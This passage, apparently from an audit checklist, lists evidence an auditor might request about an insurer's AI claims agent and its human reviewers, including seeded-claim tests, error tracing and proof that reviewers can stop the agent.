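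3. **Test results without the checker,** with the number of seeded and clean claims, the false alarms and the margin of error. The auditor should supply some of the claims, because a company that writes its own test can make it easy.
4. **The checker's score by itself** on recent claims, and the number of errors that both it and the reviewers missed.
5. **Results for the same people over time.** A team average can hide a decline among veterans if the insurer has just hired a few strong adjusters, and newcomers who have never settled claims by hand need separate figures.
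6. **Records of practice** that count only claims settled without the agent's answer.
7. **A sample of caught errors, followed to the end.** The auditor should check whether the customer received the right amount, how long it took, and whether anyone looked for the same mistake in other claims.
8. **Proof of authority.** The insurer should be able to name occasions when a reviewer held a payment or stopped the agent against a manager's wishes, and show what happened next. If there are none, the auditor can ask a reviewer to stop the agent during the visit and time how long it takes.
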